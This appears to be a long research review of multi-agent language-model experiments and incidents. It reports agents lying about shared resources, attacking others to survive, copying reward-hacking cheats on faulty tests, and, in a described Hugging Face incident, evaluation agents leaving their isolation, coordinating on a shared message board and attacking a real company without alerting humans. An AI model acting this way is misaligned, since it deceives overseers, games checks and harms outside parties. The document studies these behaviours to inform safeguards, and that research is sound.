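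The greedy kings also lowered their own payoffs. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. A king that takes it all gets a payoff of $28 and ends the game. If it takes $24 each month instead, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and the king gets $23 a month, or $276 over the whole game. A king that understood the game and cared only about its own total would therefore hold back until the last month. GPT-4o's kings came close to this. They took about $15 a month and then about $75 in the last month, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered.

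Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the other kings' behaviour. Borah gave six of the models 50 questions on each of four skills. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take, yet its kings destroyed the pool in the first round. When asked to choose between taking the maximum immediately and following a sustainable strategy with a higher total payoff, all six models chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time.

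There are two likely reasons why this knowledge did not help. The test placed the short-term and long-term strategies side by side, while a king had to think of comparing them unprompted. The king's prompt also gave a formula for the payoff "this month", which GPT-4o-mini's kings tended to maximise. Even peasants that understood the danger could not prevent it, because they could neither talk to the king nor punish it.

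Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool. Across the models, kings and bosses that took a larger share did have shorter-lived pools, but peasants sometimes contributed to the collapse. With o4-mini, peasants took more than a sustainable share in every decision, before the king had moved. GPT-5's kings took about the same share as its bosses, yet the pool lasted less than a third as long under its kings. Its peasants took more than a sustainable share in 64% of decisions, compared with 8% for its workers, perhaps because they expected the king to take whatever they left. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants always took too much, and the king saved the pool by taking less.

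When kings could misreport the pool's value, the six models in the main study did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. The king's prompt had practically suggested lying, since it included the statement that the announcement "does not need to match the true pool value". The option to misreport did not shorten the pool's life by a statistically significant amount, but it shifted more of the money to the king.

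The experiment tests how agents use power but not whether they seek it, because Borah assigned the roles and no agent could become king, extend its powers or depose another.

### Five worlds run by one company

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a larger and more elaborate simulation. The company ran five worlds with ten agents each, including a scientist, an engineer and a conflict mediator. All five had the same roles, starting conditions and rules, and only the underlying model varied. According to Verdict, four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of them. The rules explicitly prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

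Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that the researchers told the agents they needed to survive. The agents could vote on new laws and had more than 120 tools, including violence and theft (Huxiu, *AI社会实验*, 2026). The table combines results from both reports.

| World | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
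| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten agents survived |
| Mixed | 352 | Three agents survived |

These totals cover very different lengths of time. If all ten Grok agents had lived for the full four days, they would have committed about 4.6 crimes each per day. The Gemini agents committed crimes at about the same rate over 15 days, yet all of them survived, so crime alone does not explain why the Grok world died out. SAN reports that the Grok agents spent their time hurting each other instead of earning energy. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they died because they also failed to earn energy.

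Each kind of world ran only once. The agents in a world influenced one another, so ten agents do not count as ten independent tests of a model. An early fight or a chance result in the first vote could have changed the rest of the run. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the Grok and Claude worlds came from the models.

Emergence AI presents the study as an illustration of what its platform can do, and it suits that purpose better than a ranking of models. To find out what caused the violence, the company would also need to run worlds without violent tools, worlds where energy is easier to earn, and worlds without the instruction to survive. The prohibitions also make the cause harder to identify. They make the crimes more serious, because agents broke an explicit rule, but a language model may respond to a world that forbids arson and supplies a tool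 for it as if it were the start of a crime story.

### Instinct, role-play or response to payoffs

Masumori and Ikegami define a survival instinct as a tendency to put self-preservation first even when it conflicts with other goals. They think language models acquired it from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. The role-play objection is that a model trained on such writing may just be continuing the story in its prompt by doing what a starving character would do. Both explanations predict some attacks, but an instinct should persist when the story in the prompt changes.

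The list of actions may be one cue, because mentioning an attack suggests that it is an appropriate move. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since five of the eight models on the Sugarscape grid never attacked in the two-agent trials, though the prompt gave them the same option. In the Energy Society, four of the five models never used sabotage.

The genre suggested by the prompt may matter more. Pasichnyk's prompt contained no strategic advice but described each agent as "in a survival arena", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked in 9% to 15% of its actions. Neither Claude model on the Sugarscape grid attacked at all in the two-agent trials. The Claude versions and the games also differed, so the wording is only one possible reason for the gap.

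Changing individual words seems to have little effect. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" in preliminary tests and saw similar behaviour, though they give no figures. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for two models. GPT-4o-mini still took 98% of the remaining pool and destroyed it in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five, so the word "king" did not cause either model's behaviour. Borah did not repeat the test with the models that took everything when playing the king.

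Adding the sentence about a game had a larger effect, reducing GPT-4o's attacks from five of six trials to one of six. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of a real survival instinct. They argue that a model that attacked only because it thought it was playing a game should not stop when told that it is. This is a fair reply to the simplest version of the role-play objection, but the sentence could also have changed the role from a dying creature to a friendly player. And if one sentence can switch off a survival instinct, the instinct is weak. With so few trials, even the drop in attacks could be chance (*p* = 0.08 by Fisher's exact test).

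Payoffs and rules influenced behaviour too. Bosses took less than kings in most models, and GPT-4o's kings changed their behaviour in the last month, exactly when restraint stopped benefiting them. A model that was only playing a tyrant would have less reason to wait until then. Nobody has run the corresponding test for the attacks, either by removing the energy that a killer gains while keeping the Sugarscape story the same, or by keeping the payoffs the same while changing the starving creatures into, for example, programs competing for server time.

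"Survival instinct" is therefore too strong a term. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked to stay alive but walked into lethal poison to carry out a task, and agents in the Energy Society gave away energy they needed themselves. Huxiu reports that in Emergence AI's mixed world, a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Some models protect themselves in some situations, but these experiments do not show that models generally prioritize survival. Where the prompt told agents to survive, as in the Energy Society, they may simply have been following instructions when they protected themselves.

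The evidence for dominance-seeking, or behaviour aimed at control over other agents or the resources they need, is weaker still. An agent that kills a neighbour for food may only want the food, and most greedy kings lost future income without gaining any lasting control. Kings that understated the pool came closest, because they manipulated the peasants into leaving more for them, but the prompt had already described this option. A better test would let agents give up resources for the power to move last or to remove the cap on what they can take. If they gave up more than they could gain by using that power, greed alone would not explain the choice.

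## How rule-breaking passes from agent to agent

The agents in the simulated worlds read about their options in a prompt. Agents that work together can also discover an option by seeing it work for another agent. When users copied the settings of profitable assistants, imitation depended on people. Agents that read each other's work can imitate one another directly, so a method can spread as fast as they can read.

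Most experiments on how rule-breaking spreads between agents have studied reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Vaid set out the design and main analysis of each experiment in writing before running it. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

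### A faulty test and a shared record

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were forbidden to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and were told to write "ABORT" and explain why if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

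Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents that shared a file containing each teammate's code from the previous round. Each piece of code was labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

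That comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. If some problems tempt agents more than others, teams working on them will have more cheats in their records and more agents that would have cheated anyway. Experiments with planted records avoid this bias, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, for three OpenAI models.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
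|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

### Example and approval

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the method is allowed. Vaid expected approval to drive the copying, since people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Results from three of the experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna, allow a rough comparison:

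| | No cheat in the record | Cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about acceptance** | 6% | 64% |
| **Acceptance mentioned** | 44% | 96% |

In the lower left cell, agents saw no cheat and only read a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence also explains why so many agents in the teams cheated in the first round. In the upper right cell, agents saw a teammate's cheat without any label. Approval had a clear effect, but the example alone had an effect at least as large. The experiments differed in other details, so the exact sizes of the two effects are uncertain.

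Withdrawing approval reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid noted in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had received a penalty, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic system had labelled as rejected. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% with gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna.

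Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid considers the experiments with labels better evidence, because written reasoning can leave out what caused a decision. Vaid also checked whether the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, resembled its state after a user had told it that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resemblance was 0.49 for the accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the evidence.

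An agent that had copied once was more likely to cheat again. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, the share that cheated was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the others. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore mostly failed to pass through the notes, which suggests that a new agent would need more than a short summary to pick it up.

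### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, which left 191 agents free to choose.

On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

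The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this cheating. In the first round, 11% of the free agents cheated, but only the planted cheater's six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, could see its code. Seeing honest agents fail may have been another cause. In a separate experiment with small teams, no agent with an empty record cheated, but 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had seen no examples of cheating.

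On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The networks show that cheating can spread from neighbour to neighbour, but two problems with such different results are not enough to estimate how often it will.

### Warnings and reviewers

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks. When the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

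After the same warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. The warning's placement also mattered. A message in the team chat reduced cheating from 64% to 21%, but a note that an honest agent left above its own code in an accepted record made almost no difference. A chat message in which the cheater recommended its method had no effect.

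Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) cheated. It is unclear how many were copying, because Vaid reports no comparison with agents that saw no cheat in this set-up, and the sentence about acceptance had led 44% to cheat elsewhere. Even with an accurate reviewer, cheating remained above the 7% found among agents working alone.

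Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and checking whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. The second suggestion addresses a weakness in the experiment's review process, because the reviewer rejected the cheat but left it where other agents could read it.

### Which models copy

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The five OpenAI models and two small open models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But about 80% of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid used only that model for the networks and for most of the tests of warnings.

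Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first trained small open models with a leaky test program that the models could pass without solving the task. They then gave code from these models to other agents as reference material for new tasks. To count as a cheat, a submission had to contain a known trick, pass the leaky test and fail a stricter one. The table shows how often selected models cheated after seeing ten submissions from one of two cheating models.

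| Model that read the code | Source that mainly altered test reports | Source that mainly ended the test early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | 0% |

The two rankings do not directly contradict each other, because no model read the cheating code in both studies. The Claude models also varied so much that a company's name is a poor guide to how its models will behave. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a trick because it cannot carry it out. That is unlikely to explain why Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest in Vaid's experiments, since it recognised the faulty test every time.

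How often agents copied a cheat depended heavily on its form. They copied the altered reports more often than the command that ends the test early. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the trick behind the reports is in a file that looks like ordinary test equipment, while the command has no obvious connection to the task. Similarly, in one of Vaid's comparisons, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

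Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. Each agent saw only passing submissions from the agent before it, and the original cheater took part only in the first step. Across all tasks, honest solutions gradually reduced the share of cheats. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew markedly in one, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that chain, comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive.

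A short calculation explains why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share *x* of the shared submissions are cheats and each agent reads *k* of them at random. It then sees one cheat with a probability of about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after seeing one, and *u* the chance that it solves the task honestly after seeing none. The next batch will contain about *kx*θ cheats for every *u* honest solutions, so at each step the share of cheats is multiplied by about:

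*k*θ/*u*

With five references and a 5% chance of copying, the factor is 0.5 if agents solve half the tasks honestly, and the cheat dies out. If they solve only a fifth, the factor is 1.25 and the cheat spreads. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to compete with the cheats. This is selection among pieces of code, because failed submissions never reach the next agent.

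Models that had learned to cheat as programmers also cheated as planners, writing the trick into plans that other agents carried out. The system delivered fewer cheats when the programming agent or a separate checker reviewed the work, but checkers also rejected some genuine solutions.

In a 2026 case study, Paglieri and colleagues observed both cheating and resistance to it in a group of research agents. Lütje (2026) writes in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* that an exploit spread first through a shared library and then from agent to agent. Some agents reported the cheating to the group, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop it. In Lütje's summary, Paglieri and colleagues argue that agents can use a channel visible to all to object as well as to share cheats, while a hidden side channel removes the mutual visibility that leads them to object.

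### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real case, and nobody had planted an example. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an AI testing organisation, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research.

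OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed.

OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. On 8 July, a stuck agent found a way to leave messages in a shared software store and asked for help. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents involved had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

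The agents used this message board to ask questions, report results and exchange tools. They developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. METR observed imitation directly in one case. An agent set up a personal mailbox, and about seven minutes later another agent inspected it and decided in its reasoning to use the same convention. Some agents also gave orders. METR estimates that one coordinator sent around 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others.

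Most agents already knew their hidden code, because the group had found a shortcut to it. However, they had read that the grader would also check how they had obtained the code, and they expected it to fail them. Hugging Face seemed a promising place to look for information about the grader. METR had AI agents tag the motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several tags each:

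| Motive | Attackers |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained the code, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

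Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One noted this but carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then continued when a peer gave the go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The approval here came from other agents, whereas in Vaid's experiments it came from an automatic label. Some agents refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

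The counts of motives are rough. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read and tag them. METR did not check the tags in detail and could not rule out errors or deliberate distortion. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries the agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small tests.

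Imitation can explain how methods spread across the message board, but the agents were already inclined to look for such methods. OpenAI found that probing for hidden files and contacting other agents without permission both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had reinforced the probing, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised contact grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

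### Contagion or a common cause

Participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) argues that this was mostly a shared response to public discoveries, although it looks like contagion, in which each new attacker encourages others.

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a large population whose members respond to the state of the whole group, not to particular individuals. In Graber's version, each agent decides whether and when to attack. It gains from attacking only if the grader checks how it obtained its answer and the attack can help it alter the record that the grader reads. No agent attacks unless the population's confidence in such a check exceeds:

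threshold = η/(η + ψ + *C*)

Here η is the danger that agents see in attacking, ψ is how far one attacker can alter the record, and *C* is how far the whole group can. If η is 1, ψ is 0.2 and *C* is 0.8, the threshold is 50%. If a discovery triples both ψ and *C*, the threshold drops to 25%. Agents that were between 25% and 50% sure of a check then have a reason to join, and they can all do so on the same day without copying one another.

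In the basic model, each attacker gives the others a reason to wait, because with more attackers, a solution that everyone can use arrives sooner. In the version Graber ultimately favours, agents do not affect each other's decisions to attack. If the model is right, changing what agents expect from an attack could prevent it, even if nobody knows much about the agents' dispositions. Convincing them that no check existed would have removed the motive in the model, but they would also have learned that their shortcut was enough to pass.

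Graber assumes that the agents who responded to discoveries were interchangeable, that they interacted mainly through the board as a whole, and that a decision to attack was irreversible. The last assumption fits the record fairly well, since only 28 of 684 attackers stopped while they were still running. The first two leave out the coordinators. A dozen or so agents made the main discoveries, and the model takes those discoveries as given, so it cannot predict when they would happen. Graber also revised the model in stages to fit this one incident, so the final fit is weak evidence for it.

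Graber proposes testing whether orders from particular agents mattered by comparing agents that received assignments with similar agents that did not. If those with assignments attacked earlier, the board as a whole would not explain everything. METR has not published the data needed to check this. Some agents cited their peers or waited for permission, which suggests that personal influence played some part.

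Lütje studied an earlier case in which imitation was also hard to establish. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public German wiki for software developers. Within a day, they settled on common formats for sharing information. Some newcomers did not use a certain kind of marker at first. Of those that later adopted it, 40% had requested other pages containing it, compared with 32% of those that never adopted it. Lütje first interpreted this difference as transmission but withdrew the claim, because similar agents could choose both the same pages and the same markers without copying each other.

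Coordination did not clearly help the agents on the wiki either. Among 510 groups whose progress Lütje could trace, those that coordinated more did not reliably get further. The progress records were incomplete and did not show whether answers were correct, so Lütje could have missed a real benefit.

### Cheating together and cheating each other

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated their overseer but cooperated extensively with each other. They shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances so that the others could learn how the grader worked. METR noticed no free-riding. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers had little time left or believed they had already failed. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would usually have had no reason to volunteer.

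Defection harms other agents in the group, whereas reward hacking breaks a rule set by someone outside it. One action can do both, either or neither:

| | Other agents do not lose | Other agents lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the overseer's rule** | Sharing a way to fool the grader | Winning jobs from honest agents with faked test results |
| **Breaks no rule of the overseer** | Exchanging real findings as agreed | Sending filler in return for real findings |

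In Vaid's experiments, an agent that cheated did not directly harm the other agents, because the system could accept everyone's code. The agents were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the spread of cheating among them is not evidence that agents will exploit each other.

When agents compete for work, the same cheat can become a form of defection. Hu and colleagues found that agents that assign tasks could come to favour reward-hacking agents, even without cheating themselves. Suppose two agents share 100 jobs in proportion to how many tests they pass. If both are honest and pass 40%, they get 50 jobs each. If one cheats and passes every test, it gets about 71 and the honest one about 29. If both cheat, they get 50 each, but their code is unreliable and customers may leave, which would make both worse off than if they had been honest. If an operator then copies whichever agent wins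 the most jobs, cheating would spread through the copying of cheaters as well as through imitation.

On the message board, by contrast, the agents caused harm by helping each other, which strengthened an attack on a company outside the group. The people at risk needed an agent to stop cooperating with the others and alert a human.

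## What keeps defection from spreading

Defection spreads when it brings an agent more copies than restraint would. If two agents meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can remove this advantage. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, but reviewers did not stop it. Other safeguards change which agents meet, penalize exploitation, tie agents to lasting identities or change which agents people copy.

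### When copies meet copies

Defectors win a one-round prisoner's dilemma when agents meet at random. The outcome can change if agents tend to meet their own type, which is called assortment. Take the research agents who swap findings, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that each agent meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of a large population, in which a share *x* cooperates. The average payoffs are then:

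cooperator = 3*r* + (1 − *r*) × 3*x*

defector = *r* + (1 − *r*) × (5*x* + 1 − *x*) = 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of cooperating:

advantage = 3*r* − 1 − (1 − *r*)*x*

The cooperators' advantage shrinks as they become more common, because defectors then earn 5 points in more of their random meetings. When almost everyone cooperates, *x* is close to 1 and the advantage is close to 4*r* − 2. If *r* is at least one half, the advantage is positive in every mixed population, and cooperation spreads from any starting share above zero. When cooperators are very rare, the advantage is close to 3*r* − 1. If *r* is at most one third, the advantage is negative in every mixed population, and defection takes over.

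Between one third and one half, cooperators gain when they are rare and lose when they are common. The two types coexist at the share where the advantage is zero:

*x* = (3*r* − 1)/(1 − *r*)

| Chance of meeting one's own type (*r*) | Cooperators in the long run | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 64% | 2.4 |
| 1/2 or more | 100% | 3.0 |

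A company that has its own agents work mainly with each other raises *r*, even if it does so only for convenience. Cooperation within the lineage can then survive without memory or punishment. However, *r* measures how often agents meet others that behave as they do, and shared ancestry doesn't guarantee that. If a rewritten prompt turns one copy into a defector, it earns 5 points from each cooperating relative it meets. Assortment limits the defector's spread only once its own copies mostly meet each other.

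Assortment also does not sustain cooperation between lineages. Suppose the agents of one clannish lineage cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, while the rest of the population always cooperates. If agents meet their own lineage with probability *r* and otherwise meet at random, the clannish agents average (1 − *r*)(2 + *x*) points more than the others, where *x* is now the clannish lineage's share of the population. This advantage is positive for any *r* below 1, so the lineage spreads.

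If every lineage behaves this way and *r* is one half, agents average 2.1 points with ten equally large lineages, 2.5 with two and 3 with one. Defection among the agents would therefore end if one lineage gained complete numerical dominance. This could still be bad for people, because the agents could cooperate against outsiders, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Rewarding agents for helping relatives

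A developer could also change what agents learn to pursue. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, borrowed the biological idea that an organism can spread its genes by helping relatives that carry them. They gave each agent a string of numbers as its "genotype". The similarity *h* between two agents is the share of positions at which their strings match. After a game, each agent receives:

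reward = own payoff + *h* × the other agent's payoff

The strings 1111 and 1110 match in three of four positions, so *h* is 0.75. With the payoffs used above, an agent facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5.25 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 3.75 for cooperating and 1.75 for defecting. Cooperating gives the higher reward in both cases, as it does for any *h* above two-thirds. In a simpler version of the dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and raises the other agent's by *b*. Cooperating is then the better choice when *hb* exceeds *c*, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule.

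Rosseau and colleagues tested this reward on simple learning programs, not on language models. In one experiment, each of 64 agents had a different string of six binary digits. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see the strings, and they learned a separate response to each opponent. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added reward, they all defected.

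In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They formed eight communities of eight agents, each with its own genotype. Cooperation was more common when most links stayed within communities, so assortment and the added reward together promoted cooperation.

Neither experiment included reproduction, so payoffs influenced what the agents learned but not how many copies they left. If operators kept copying the agents with the highest individual earnings, agents that made sacrifices for relatives would leave fewer copies than agents trained without the added reward. The genotypes were also just labels that the experimenters assigned. A developer could give all its agents the same label, which would make each agent value the others' payoffs as much as its own, but a rival company would have little reason to use that label too.

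Rosseau and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a test in a world where agents forage, fight and reproduce. They expect agents to favour closer relatives when resources become scarce. In their example, types B and C each share 60% of their genes with type A but only 20% with each other. If scarcity made cooperation worthwhile only between agents that share more than 50% of their genes, B and C would probably learn to attack each other, while A might mediate or help one of them wipe out the other. Rosseau and colleagues do not claim that their proposal would prevent such conflict.

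### Punishment and voted limits

A fine can make defection unprofitable regardless of which agents meet. A research agent gains at most 2 points per meeting by defecting, so an expected fine of more than 2 points removes the incentive. If the others catch only one defection in four, the fine must exceed 8 points. But the punisher often loses something too. An agent that cooperates and leaves the punishing to others then earns more than one that punishes, so selection can weaken enforcement even while every agent still cooperates.

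Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, combined costly punishment with imitation and voting. Their agents fished in a shared lake and had to consume a fixed amount each round, so an agent that caught too little eventually starved. The agents could punish one another at their own expense, learned how some of the others were doing, and voted on a common harvest limit. Unlike the agents in GovSim, they were not told how their catches would affect their later payoffs.

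The researchers first ran the simulation with ten simple, rule-based programs. Each program proposed a fishing limit, and the median became the limit for the group. Programs sometimes inspected one another and fined those that had exceeded the limit. They also sometimes copied the strategy of a richer program. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner. Heavier fines generally helped the group survive when the fish regrew at a moderate rate, though the effect was not linear.

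They then replaced the programs with language models, which decided for themselves whom to punish and wrote and voted on rules in ordinary language. Agents started with either an altruistic principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The researchers ran each setting ten times, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

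In the harsh environment, where fish regrew slowly, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o survived longer if they started out altruistic. Smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting principle. In the rich environment, with three times the growth rate, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better with a selfish start, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Taking more is therefore not always defection, since a group can also die from too much restraint. The contrast between larger and smaller models is uncertain in the rich environment, where the effect of the starting principle did not differ significantly between models (*p* = 0.449).

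Gupta and colleagues tested what helped by removing imitation, voting or both in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. They report average survival for the three reduced versions and for all runs together, which is enough to calculate the average for the full version.

| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitation nor voting | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Imitation and voting | about 23 |
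| Voting only | 27.1 |

Voting on a shared limit helped much more than imitation. When groups started out selfish, voting alone kept them going for an average of 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that imitation can destabilise a selfish group because agents copy short-term winners, which in a lake may be the agents that overfish. GPT-4o was an exception, lasting only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models.

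None of these comparisons isolated the effect of punishment. The evidence that punishment preserved the lake comes from the simple programs, so the study does not show whether it helped the language models.

### Choosing to join a sanctioning institution

A group also needs its members to accept enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* introduced SanctSim, a public goods game in which agents can avoid enforcement. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined either an institution whose members could reward and punish each other or one without sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its institution's common fund, which grew by 60% and was shared equally among the members.

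If all seven agents join the same institution, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token it puts in, so it loses about 15.4 tokens by contributing all 20. The other six could offset this loss with 15.4 tokens of rewards, since each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token. Punishment requires fewer tokens, because each token spent on it takes three from the target. To impose a fine large enough to deter an agent from contributing nothing, the other six would spend about 5 tokens altogether, and they would not have to spend them if the threat worked.

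The table shows averages over all rounds. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round under full cooperation and 40 under universal free-riding.

| Model | Chose sanctioning institution | Tokens contributed | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
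| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Three of the four models without reasoning training joined the sanctioning institution almost every time, and none of the four free-rode. Sanctions may not be the reason, since GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, and GPT-4o-mini never free-rode even though it chose the institution without sanctions in about 41% of cases. The agents also picked their own institution, so those already inclined to contribute may have been more likely to join the one with sanctions. Assigning agents to institutions at random would separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of this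 self-selection.

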